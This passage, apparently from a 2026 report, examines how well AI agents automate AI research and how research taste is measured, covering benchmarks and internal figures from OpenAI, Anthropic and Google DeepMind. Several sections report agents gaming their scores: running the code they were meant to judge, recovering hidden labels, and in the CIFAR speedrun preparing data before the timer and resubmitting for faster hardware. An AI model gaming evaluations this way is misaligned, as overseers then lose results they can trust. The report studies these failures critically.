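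After at most ten rounds, the best results were as follows:

| | Mathematics accuracy after post-training | Time to pretrain |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human solution | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The two human results set very different standards. The search beat the 68.8% scored by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem as an assignment, but it fell far short of the 2.1-minute record on a public leaderboard.

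On the pretraining problem, GPT-5 found clearly better solutions in three rounds of search with feedback than by generating the same number of ideas without it. But GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, and only Opus 4.5 kept finding better solutions. Sonnet's winning post-training method, found in an early round, removed two corrections from the standard training formula and tuned the settings. Opus's best pretraining recipe combined wider layers, extra connections between layers, and averaging of the model's weights over time. Both are closer to skilled tinkering than to a new research direction. Si and colleagues did not test whether either works on larger models.

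### Why reinforcement learning converged on simple ideas

Evolutionary search gives the model better examples without changing the model itself. Si and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that it produces high-scoring ideas more often. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, using each idea's score as the reward and giving zero to ideas whose code failed.

The average idea improved, with average accuracy on the post-training problem rising from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds. But the best idea in each round, which is what counts in research, did not improve. On the pretraining problem, the model increasingly proposed the same two simple changes: replacing a standard component with a close relative, and averaging saved copies of the model. These made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 in the last.

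The reward explains much of this. If an idea's code runs with probability *c* and scores *s* when it does, its expected reward is

$$E[\text{reward}] = c \cdot s$$

Suppose a simple idea runs 95% of the time and scores 0.50, while an ambitious one runs 40% of the time and scores 0.65. Their expected rewards are 0.475 and 0.26, so training pushes the model toward the simple idea. Evolutionary search keeps the highest score found so far, so it would select the ambitious idea as soon as one attempt ran. In the experiment, ideas that followed long reasoning failed to run more often, and the model learned to reason less before proposing an idea.

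The team tried to fix this by rewarding longer output, which kept the reasoning long but did not raise the scores, and by penalizing similarity to earlier ideas, which preserved variety but did not produce markedly better ideas. They stopped these runs early, so a different reward might still work. For now, the result is a reason to doubt that training on experimental scores alone will lead models to propose bold ideas.

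### The weak-to-strong experiment

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave an open problem in AI safety to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main test, a model with 0.5 billion parameters labeled which of two chatbot replies was better, making many mistakes, and a model with 4 billion parameters had to learn from those labels.

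The measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model's score with weak labels} - \text{weak model's score}}{\text{strong model's score with correct labels} - \text{weak model's score}}$$

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 in computing and model fees. If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a PGR of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

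The comparison favors the agents. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked about 112 hours together, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning known methods rather than looking for new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and created the scoring rubric. Still, the agents designed all their own experiments, and some of their methods were unusual. One method kept only the training examples whose labels matched how the strong model already grouped similar texts, and it scored 0.75.

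People also helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own answers, and their results were worse. Wen and colleagues therefore question whether such work needs taste at all or "just diversity", since a plain idea can outperform an elegant one when both are tested. That argument is persuasive when testing both takes few resources.

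The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted:

- On a mathematics version of the task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so they could ignore the weak model.
- On a coding version, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge.
- They trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that did best on the test and used it to train the next generation.
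- They changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels.

Wen and colleagues used the chatbot task for the main result because it was harder to exploit, but unlimited scoring probably inflated the 0.97 somewhat. Inflation can't fully explain the result, because the best method also worked on the mathematics and coding data when the team allowed only its settings to change. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

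A method that had scored 0.78 in the original test failed to transfer to a production model. When Wen and colleagues adapted it to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own systems, the improvement was half a point, which could have been chance. They tried only one way of drawing out the larger model's judgments and suspect that it worked poorly. They also warn that agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with, which is a serious limitation for a company that wants to use small experiments to improve large models.

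### Agents against 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a broader test. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to make small open models less prone to ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to requests designed to get around safety training. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten.

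| | Human researchers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 8 hours per proposal | Up to 48 hours for a team of five |
| Feedback | None, since they could not test or revise their proposals | A score after every trial, plus the other agents' results |
| Attempts | 30 proposals across seven behaviors | About 150 scored methods per behavior |
| Cost | $150 an hour | About $4 an hour per agent in model fees |

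The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven behaviors, and the agents took the lead after 6.4 hours on average. Because the people could not iterate, Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison. Picking the best of 150 also favors the agents, since normally distributed noise alone would put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

The proposals on deception suggest that the agents' advantage came from being able to see what went wrong and refine their methods, an opportunity the human researchers did not have. The best human proposal and the best agent method were both based on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives when asked plainly. The agent's version added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. This taught the model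 to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it read.

Thirty runs in which agents started from a human proposal did about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction. This suggests that one more expert proposal adds little when an agent can test 150 methods. It doesn't show that agents can do without human ideas, because both groups had read the same survey of published research.

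In this study, the agents' work held up better on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behavior, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The comparison is biased in the agent's favor because the agent had been optimizing for this kind of audit, which covered only the ten behaviors.

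The researchers detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 trials. Most cases involved rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, and none became a reported result.

### Real and apparent gains on the CIFAR speedrun

The CIFAR speedrun is a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, as fast as possible on one GPU. The record was 1.98 seconds. In 2026, evaluators gave three models five attempts each to beat it, without internet access. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not beat the record, but Claude Fable 5 cut the time by 7.6%, to 1.83 seconds.

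Fable 5 did this by training on shrunken images first and moving to full size later, so the early steps took less time. The technique was common in contests with larger images, but nobody had published a CIFAR record that used it. The other two models also thought of it but didn't try it, even though testing it would have taken very little effort. Opus 4.8 wrongly recalled that an existing solution already worked that way. Both models failed at selecting the idea rather than at generating it.

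The automatic timer had recorded a 22% improvement for Fable 5. Much of that came from gaming the specification, meaning the model met the letter of the task while defeating its purpose. It prepared training data before the clock started, resubmitted the same program in the hope of getting a faster machine, and paused for a minute to let the chip cool. In its notes, the model distinguished these tricks from real speedups, but it doesn't seem to have considered them cheating. It introduced several of them after it had declared the work finished and the software had prompted it to keep improving.

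With a score, people didn't have to choose ideas, but they still had to audit the results. The evaluators had to read the code, remove the tricks and run the solution 200 times to find the real gain.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics in late 2026 provides the best evidence that models can contribute new ideas when checking is reliable. Lean, a proof-checking language, verifies every step of a proof written in it. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, guiding the search himself and crediting the model with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according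 to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). In October, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as described in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Alpöge's proof took months of expert-guided work, whereas most results in an earlier OpenAI batch came from a single prompt, according to a comparison cited in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Someone still has to make sure that the Lean code states the intended theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026), quoting Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), notes that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. AI research has no equivalent of Lean, because no program can certify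 that a training method will still work on a much larger model.

### What the method needs

Trial and error works only if there is enough compute to run many trials. In the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, each method trained for about 30 minutes on one GPU, so 150 methods took roughly 75 GPU-hours. If each had needed three days, the same search would have taken 450 GPU-days. The researchers expect this problem with harder failures, which may appear only after an agent has worked for days. They propose training models to predict which experiments will succeed, so that teams can reserve compute-heavy experiments for the most promising ideas. Making such predictions is a form of research taste, which becomes valuable again when a team can't test everything.

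The score also has to track what people care about. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents optimize a single test of resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads), the best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that test. On two related tests it had not seen, it closed 2% and −12%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. The main experiment avoided this by combining three to five tests in a geometric mean:

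$$\text{score} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} g_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Here *g<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the gap closed on test *i*, and a method that fails to improve any one of the tests scores zero. Even this score became less informative among the highest-scoring methods. In the audit for deception, the winning method did no better than one from the middle of the ranking. The researchers audited only four methods for each of two behaviors, so they couldn't tell whether gains had stopped or merely slowed.

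Agents can start this kind of research only after someone has turned the goal into a number. Rare or newly discovered failures have no benchmark, so agents have nothing to optimize. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. Models did badly at designing such evaluations in METR's November test, so for now people have to do it.

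## Tests of research taste

Where trial and error can't replace research taste, a forecast needs an estimate of how good the models' taste is. Taste is hard to test because someone first has to decide which research decisions are right. Testers have judged this by experts' preferences, later citations, project outcomes and experimental results. In 2026, the same generation of models looked no better than guessing on some of these tests and as good as experts on others.

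### Agreement with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

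At first the researchers hardly agreed with one another. When one of them preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time. Recordings of the discussions show that they often had different expectations of a technique or weighed importance and novelty differently. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only comparisons in which one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. On the 92 pairs that remained, scores from researchers outside that discussion matched the confident researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time, which is the human baseline.

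The best of nineteen models, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferences 60% of the time. For that score on 92 pairs, the rough 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{92}} \approx 0.10$$

or ten points either way, which gives a range of 50 to 70%. The human figure has a margin of about nine points, so Fable 5 was probably worse than the researchers on these pairs. But the result barely distinguishes Fable 5 from a coin, and it can't establish that Fable 5 is better than a model that scored 55%. Even this reading is generous. The 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals, so they are not independent, and if nineteen models had all guessed at random, the best of them would have scored about 60% on average. The main reason to think that Fable 5 has some skill is that its score rose from 48 to 60% when it reasoned for longer. It rose by the same amount in a harder format, where the model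 scored one proposal at a time.

Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance on TASTE, although they were among the leading models on general tests of agents. This result provides no evidence that this kind of judgment improves along with models' other abilities.

Some of the models' errors came from focusing on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which Baig and colleagues had told them not to do. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. The models' choices also changed depending on which proposal came first.

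The comparison favored the humans in one respect, because they could argue with a colleague while the models judged alone. But the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, which is little time to judge a project that would take several months. The main flaw is that nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark can't show whether the researchers' preferences were right.

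### Citations and journals

*TastyBench*, a 2025 post by Parv Mahajan and two coauthors, used citations instead of opinions. The team took 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and counted each paper's citations over its first 15 months. They fitted a straight line to each count:

$$C(t) = a + bt$$

The slope *b* is the paper's citation velocity, or how quickly other researchers took it up. The team showed models the core ideas of two papers at a time, had them choose between the two, and combined the choices into a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all failed to predict the order, and longer summaries of the methods didn't help much. Gemini's ranking reached a correlation of 0.525 with the actual ranking when it was given each paper's full introduction and methods, but those sections often discuss the results.

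No humans attempted the task, so it's unclear whether anyone could do it. The team had excluded papers with fewer than 20 citations, so the models had to distinguish successful papers from slightly more successful ones. Citations also depend on things that have little to do with the idea. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, point to the venue's prestige and the authors' connections, which someone deciding whether to pursue an idea can't see.

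Gong and colleagues asked models and human experts to guess which of four journal tiers had published a management study, given a short description of its question and theory. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Eleven leading models averaged 31.1% accuracy, and a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members reached 41.6%. A model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on about 4,500 earlier studies, reached 59.2%.

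The small model had learned what journals accept, which may reflect fashion as much as quality. Its result still matters for forecasts because it suggests that a low score on a taste test can mean that nobody has trained a model for the task. Such a score could rise quickly once a company works on the task.

### Next steps judged in hindsight

Most research decisions are much smaller than choosing a project. Anthropic looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher made a choice that sent the session off course. Anthropic gave several Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to suggest a next step. Another Claude, which had information about how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than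 the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so almost any sensible suggestion had a good chance of beating the researcher's choice. A second researcher looking at the same moments might also have beaten it most of the time. Without testing that, we can't tell from the 64% whether Mythos Preview has better or worse judgment than Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic warns that the test is not a like-for-like comparison.

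Anthropic also tried 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong. There the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The two figures allow a rough estimate of how a model would do on a mixture of good and bad human decisions. If a share *f* of the decisions are detours and the rest are strong, the model wins

$$0.64f + 0.20(1-f)$$

of the comparisons. If one decision in five is a detour, that comes to 29%. The model would draw level only if 68% of the researcher's decisions were detours. Real decisions are often neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and Anthropic gives the 20% for its models in general rather than for Mythos Preview, so the exact numbers don't mean much. They do show how strongly the result depends on which moments one picks.

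Another problem is that the judge knew where the researcher's step had led but had to imagine where the model's would have led. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) avoids this by comparing two next steps from the same point in a task, after agents have followed both to the end and an automatic grader has scored the results. It also includes a filter to remove pairs in which one option looks better even without any knowledge of the task.

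Anthropic's test is better evidence that models are improving than that they match people. All the models were tested on the same moments, so selecting moments where people made mistakes affects their scores equally. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the improvement from 51% to 64% is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Predicting which method will win

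Experimental results are a firmer standard than opinion. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict which of two ideas had done better on a set of benchmarks. The pairs of ideas came from conference papers and included, for example, two ways of getting around a model's safety training. OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing on 1,585 pairs, even when it could look up related papers. A system the team trained on 6,000 other pairs got 77% right. On ideas in natural language processing it got 64.4%, well ahead of human experts.

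As in the journal study, training for the task mattered more than general ability. A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), takes pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trains 8-billion-parameter models to pick the winner from each pair.

The main flaw is that these pairs come from published work, while researchers choosing what to do next face many ideas that will never reach a paper. Wen, Si and colleagues did also try their system on some unpublished ideas. Researchers may also care less about which of two methods scores higher than about whether either is worth the compute. And predicting a winner is only one part of taste, which also includes deciding what to do after a surprising result.

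### Taste measured in compute saved

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests a series of decisions. It reports the full results of the P-Zero Research evaluation, whose preliminary results AI Futures Project had cited. The evaluation has eight tasks, including selecting training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details private so that no model can learn the answers in advance.

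To separate taste from engineering, the test divides the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model or person being tested, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports the results, and the Researcher decides what to try next. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, or 120 hours have passed in total. Two AI monitors check that both agents keep to their roles.

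Dividing the work doesn't seem to have hurt the models' performance. Opus 4.8 performed about as well when it did both jobs itself as when it had to explain every experiment to a separate Coder.

For the human baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and didn't allow them to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and limits as the models, and the best attempt became the baseline.

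The main measure is the compute multiplier:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{GPU hours the model needs to reach that score}}$$

The comparison uses the final score of the model or the expert, whichever did worse. If a model takes 20 hours to reach the score the expert reached in 40, its multiplier is 2. Its better choices then save as much time as a chip that runs every experiment twice as fast.

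| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.06–0.28 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.64–1.85 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 7 |

The figure for Opus 5 is consistent with the preliminary report that it was level with experts, but the interval includes anything from a third less efficient than the experts to almost twice as efficient. Opus 5.5 beat the baseline, at an average cost of $282 per attempt compared with $9,123 for an expert. The comparison was fairly strict, because it set the average of a model's attempts against the best human attempt. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ enormously between them.

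The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The experts also usually changed one thing at a time, whereas Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea halfway through.

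Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the field. The experts' submissions had no new components either, and 72% of them combined known methods. The tasks apparently reward combining known methods skillfully, so they can't show whether models are worse than people at inventing something new.

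### How fast is taste improving?

Jaffe and Sherburn found that the leading models' compute multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. In the same runs, the models' final scores relative to the experts' had doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no clear acceleration.

A likely reason is that scores rise slowly late in a project, so a small improvement in the result corresponds to many hours of compute. Suppose the score *S* depends on the compute *C* as follows:

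$$S \propto C^{0.2}$$

Doubling the compute would then raise the score by only 15%. A model that chose experiments well enough to score 15% higher with the same compute would therefore have a multiplier of 2. The three-month doubling refers to the compute saved, not the quality of the results.

A prediction test also suggests slower progress. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main runs, given the earlier scores from the same run. The crudest forecast is that the next score will equal the last one, and random variation between runs limits how accurate any forecast can be. Models had closed about half the gap between the crudest forecast's accuracy and that limit. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by about October 2030.

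TasteVal's main flaw is that every task supplies the problem, a clean score and quick experiments on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the score matters by hiding it on four tasks. The models knew that a score existed but not how it worked, so they had to build their own measures of progress. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts could also see the score, so the models might compare better with people who had to work without it.

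To substitute for the missing score, Opus 5 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess at the hidden test's contents. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing a good substitute for a missing score is a form of taste that researchers at AI companies need constantly.

### Why the tests disagree

Claude Opus 5 did about as well as experts on TasteVal but scored near chance on TASTE. These results are compatible because the two benchmarks measure different skills. On TASTE, the model had to judge from a written proposal whether a project was worth starting. On TasteVal, someone had already chosen the problem, and the model could run experiments, discover its mistakes and try something else. A researcher with poor first guesses who learns quickly from results would do badly on TASTE and well on TasteVal.

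Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar split in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, which benchmarked models against the published work of the political scientist Jim Snyder. The newest models designed better studies than Snyder's but mostly failed to pick better questions. According to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra had a win rate of 93% for study design, while no OpenAI model won more than half the comparisons of research questions. Claude Fable 5.1 was the only model that clearly did better than Snyder at choosing questions.

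The other reason for the disagreement is that agreeing with experts differs from being right. Suppose an expert picks the better proposal with probability *a*, a model does so with probability *m*, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that they agree is

$$P(\text{agree}) = ma + (1-m)(1-a)$$

If two experts are each right 87% of the time, they will agree about 77% of the time, as experts do on TASTE. A model that was always right would then score 87%. But if experts are right only half the time, every model will score 50%, even one that is always right.

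The Stanford reviewers came close to this second case, since their scores for untested ideas had almost no relation to how the projects turned out. Agreement among TASTE's researchers doesn't rule it out, because people who share a mistaken assumption will agree. A model that learned the same assumption from its training data could also score well without being right. So Fable 5's 60% may reflect poor judgment by the model, by the researchers or by both.

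### What a forecast can use

TasteVal would best inform a forecast of automated AI research. It grades decisions by their results, and it tested people and models under nearly identical conditions. Its unit also suits forecasting, because some forecasting models include taste as a parameter that multiplies the value of experiment compute. Forecasters have no comparable way to convert 60% agreement with experts, or a correlation with citations, into a rate of progress.

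A forecaster should still adjust the figures for research without a ready-made score. Halving Opus 5.5's multiplier, in line with the experiment on hidden scores, would reduce it to about 1.15, close to the experts. But if the multiplier doubles every three months, the models would recover that loss in three months. The adjustment therefore matters a lot for estimating what models can do today but much less for a 2030 forecast, unless progress is also slower when the score is hidden. Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 lost similar proportions, which gives no sign of slower progress, but two models on four tasks are weak evidence.

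TasteVal offers no such help with choosing problems. TASTE comes closer to that skill, but its sample is too small to show a trend and its answers may be wrong. Researchers could improve it by carrying out a random selection of the proposals, as the Stanford team did with its ideas, and checking whose preferences predicted the useful results. The human-written proposals behind the benchmark were for four-month projects by one or two people, so this would take a lot of work, though agents could now do much of the engineering.

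## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind report from inside

Benchmarks of research taste evaluate decisions in situations constructed for the test. AI companies can also observe agents working on the companies' own research, and in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published figures on this. Each company chose what to count and what to publish, so the definitions matter as much as the figures.

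### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to the website AI Productivity. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days.

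Under this definition, a person chooses the problem and specifies the task before the intern starts. The milestone therefore covers experimental engineering and perhaps some tactical taste, but not the choice of research direction. It may also be easier than the original goal. According to a summary of Will Douglas Heaven's article *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, the planned intern could tackle such tasks "independently", whereas the September definition has it working under human direction. The two may differ only in wording, since the earlier description is a journalist's paraphrase.

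According to OpenAI's most quoted figure, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so this is about 25 hours of running time per human workday, or roughly one agent per researcher running day and night. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked.

The *Fortune* article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) presents this as more than three days of "research output" for every day that people work. But OpenAI measured how long its agents ran, not how much they produced. An agent might finish an afternoon's coding in ten minutes, or spend all night repeating a mistake. Two days later, *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, correctly described the same figure as agent effort.

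Use also varied widely between researchers. The median researcher by use consumed more than $600 of model time a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that would come to about $150,000 and $1.75 million. A few heavy users may therefore account for much of the 3.1 average.

OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. But its available computing power had grown significantly since 2025, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents.

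### Agent activity across six phases

When Epoch AI published its list of AI research tasks in June 2026, it suggested that companies use the list to classify their internal records of AI use. Less than three months later, OpenAI sorted the tokens its agents produced (the word fragments that models read and write) into Epoch's six phases of research and compared January with August.

| Phase | Work it includes | Agent activity at OpenAI, January to August 2026 |
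|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Grew, but high-level planning is still a minimal share |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Grew |
| Build | Code and datasets | Grew; research and infrastructure code was already the largest category in January |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Grew, with a notable rise in monitoring runs |
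| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment and outside work | Grew |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions | Grew |

Technical help also grew markedly. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. (Kahn reports that several teams stopped.)

Kahn also writes that high-level planning is a minimal share of the work researchers hand off. This is probably true, but the token counts are poor evidence for it, because decisions take few tokens. Suppose an agent writes 200 tokens recommending one of the six sparse-attention variants and then 50,000 tokens building and debugging it. Planning would account for 0.4% of its output, even if the researcher had followed the recommendation without question. An agent that decides during a coding task to start with a smaller model is also using taste,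 but a classifier might well count those tokens as building.

OpenAI gives better evidence by stating directly that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up. Together with the definition of the intern, this statement supports the secondary reports that agents make few of the high-level decisions. It doesn't show how many smaller decisions researchers now leave to agents.

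Token counts also measure how much people use AI, not how far AI has automated the work. Epoch AI measures automation by rating each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. The intern, as OpenAI defines it, would rate about 3 or 4 on well-defined tasks.

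### How often agents succeed without help

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several groups, but agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.

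This puts an upper limit on how often agents succeeded alone:

$$P(\text{success without help}) = P(\text{success}) \times P(\text{no intervention} \mid \text{success}) < \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{success})$$

If agents had succeeded on 80% of these tasks, for example, they would have succeeded without help on fewer than 40%. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, since a researcher can interrupt an agent that would have recovered by itself. But researchers presumably delegate the tasks they expect agents to manage, so the rate across all research tasks of this length could be lower. OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear, which are probably common in open-ended research.

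These results are consistent with the claim about the intern, because an intern works under direction. But they suggest that a researcher who delegates a day's work has to check on it before the next morning.

Anthropic reports higher success rates by a different measure. It counts a coding session as successful if another Claude model judges that the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, an engineer asked Claude to find out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time and traced the problem to an obscure debugging flag in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days. Someone had to notice that the crashes mattered, but after that the agent could tell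 whether each attempt had worked, so the task was open-ended in a much narrower sense than the experiments where agents had to write a paper.

### Eight times the code and four times the output

In June 2026, Anthropic published three figures about productivity. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI.

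The 80% figure is probably not too high, since Anthropic's system misses some of the code Claude writes. But it does not measure how much labor AI saves. If engineers used to spend 30% of their time writing code and now hand 80% of that writing to AI, they save at most 24% of their time. That would make them about 1.3 times as fast, or less once the time they spend reviewing the results is counted.

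Lines of code are an even less reliable measure, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI tends to write longer code than people do. *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, from the software-analytics company DX, reports that the median pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) in the company's data grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026. If Anthropic's changes had grown in the same proportion, eight times as many lines would mean about five times as many changes.

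Some of the additional code also does work that nobody would have considered worth an engineer's time. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because it would not have assigned anyone to do them.

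Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, such as meetings and planning, faster coding can increase the amount of code only until that other work takes up the whole day. Engineers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their output. An eightfold increase would be possible only for engineers who had spent seven eighths of their time coding. Either the other work is more flexible than this model assumes, or much of the new code contributes less than the old code did. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree about the assumptions.

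The staff poll avoids part of this problem because it asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. But respondents had to imagine working without AI, which becomes harder as people lose the habit. One Anthropic employee reported writing no code personally for about five months. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions, and people's poor ability to estimate such effects.

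Even if the fourfold gain in each person's output is accurate, it would not mean that AI improves four times as fast. The work also has to be reviewed, wait for available chips and prove worthwhile.

### Has progress itself sped up?

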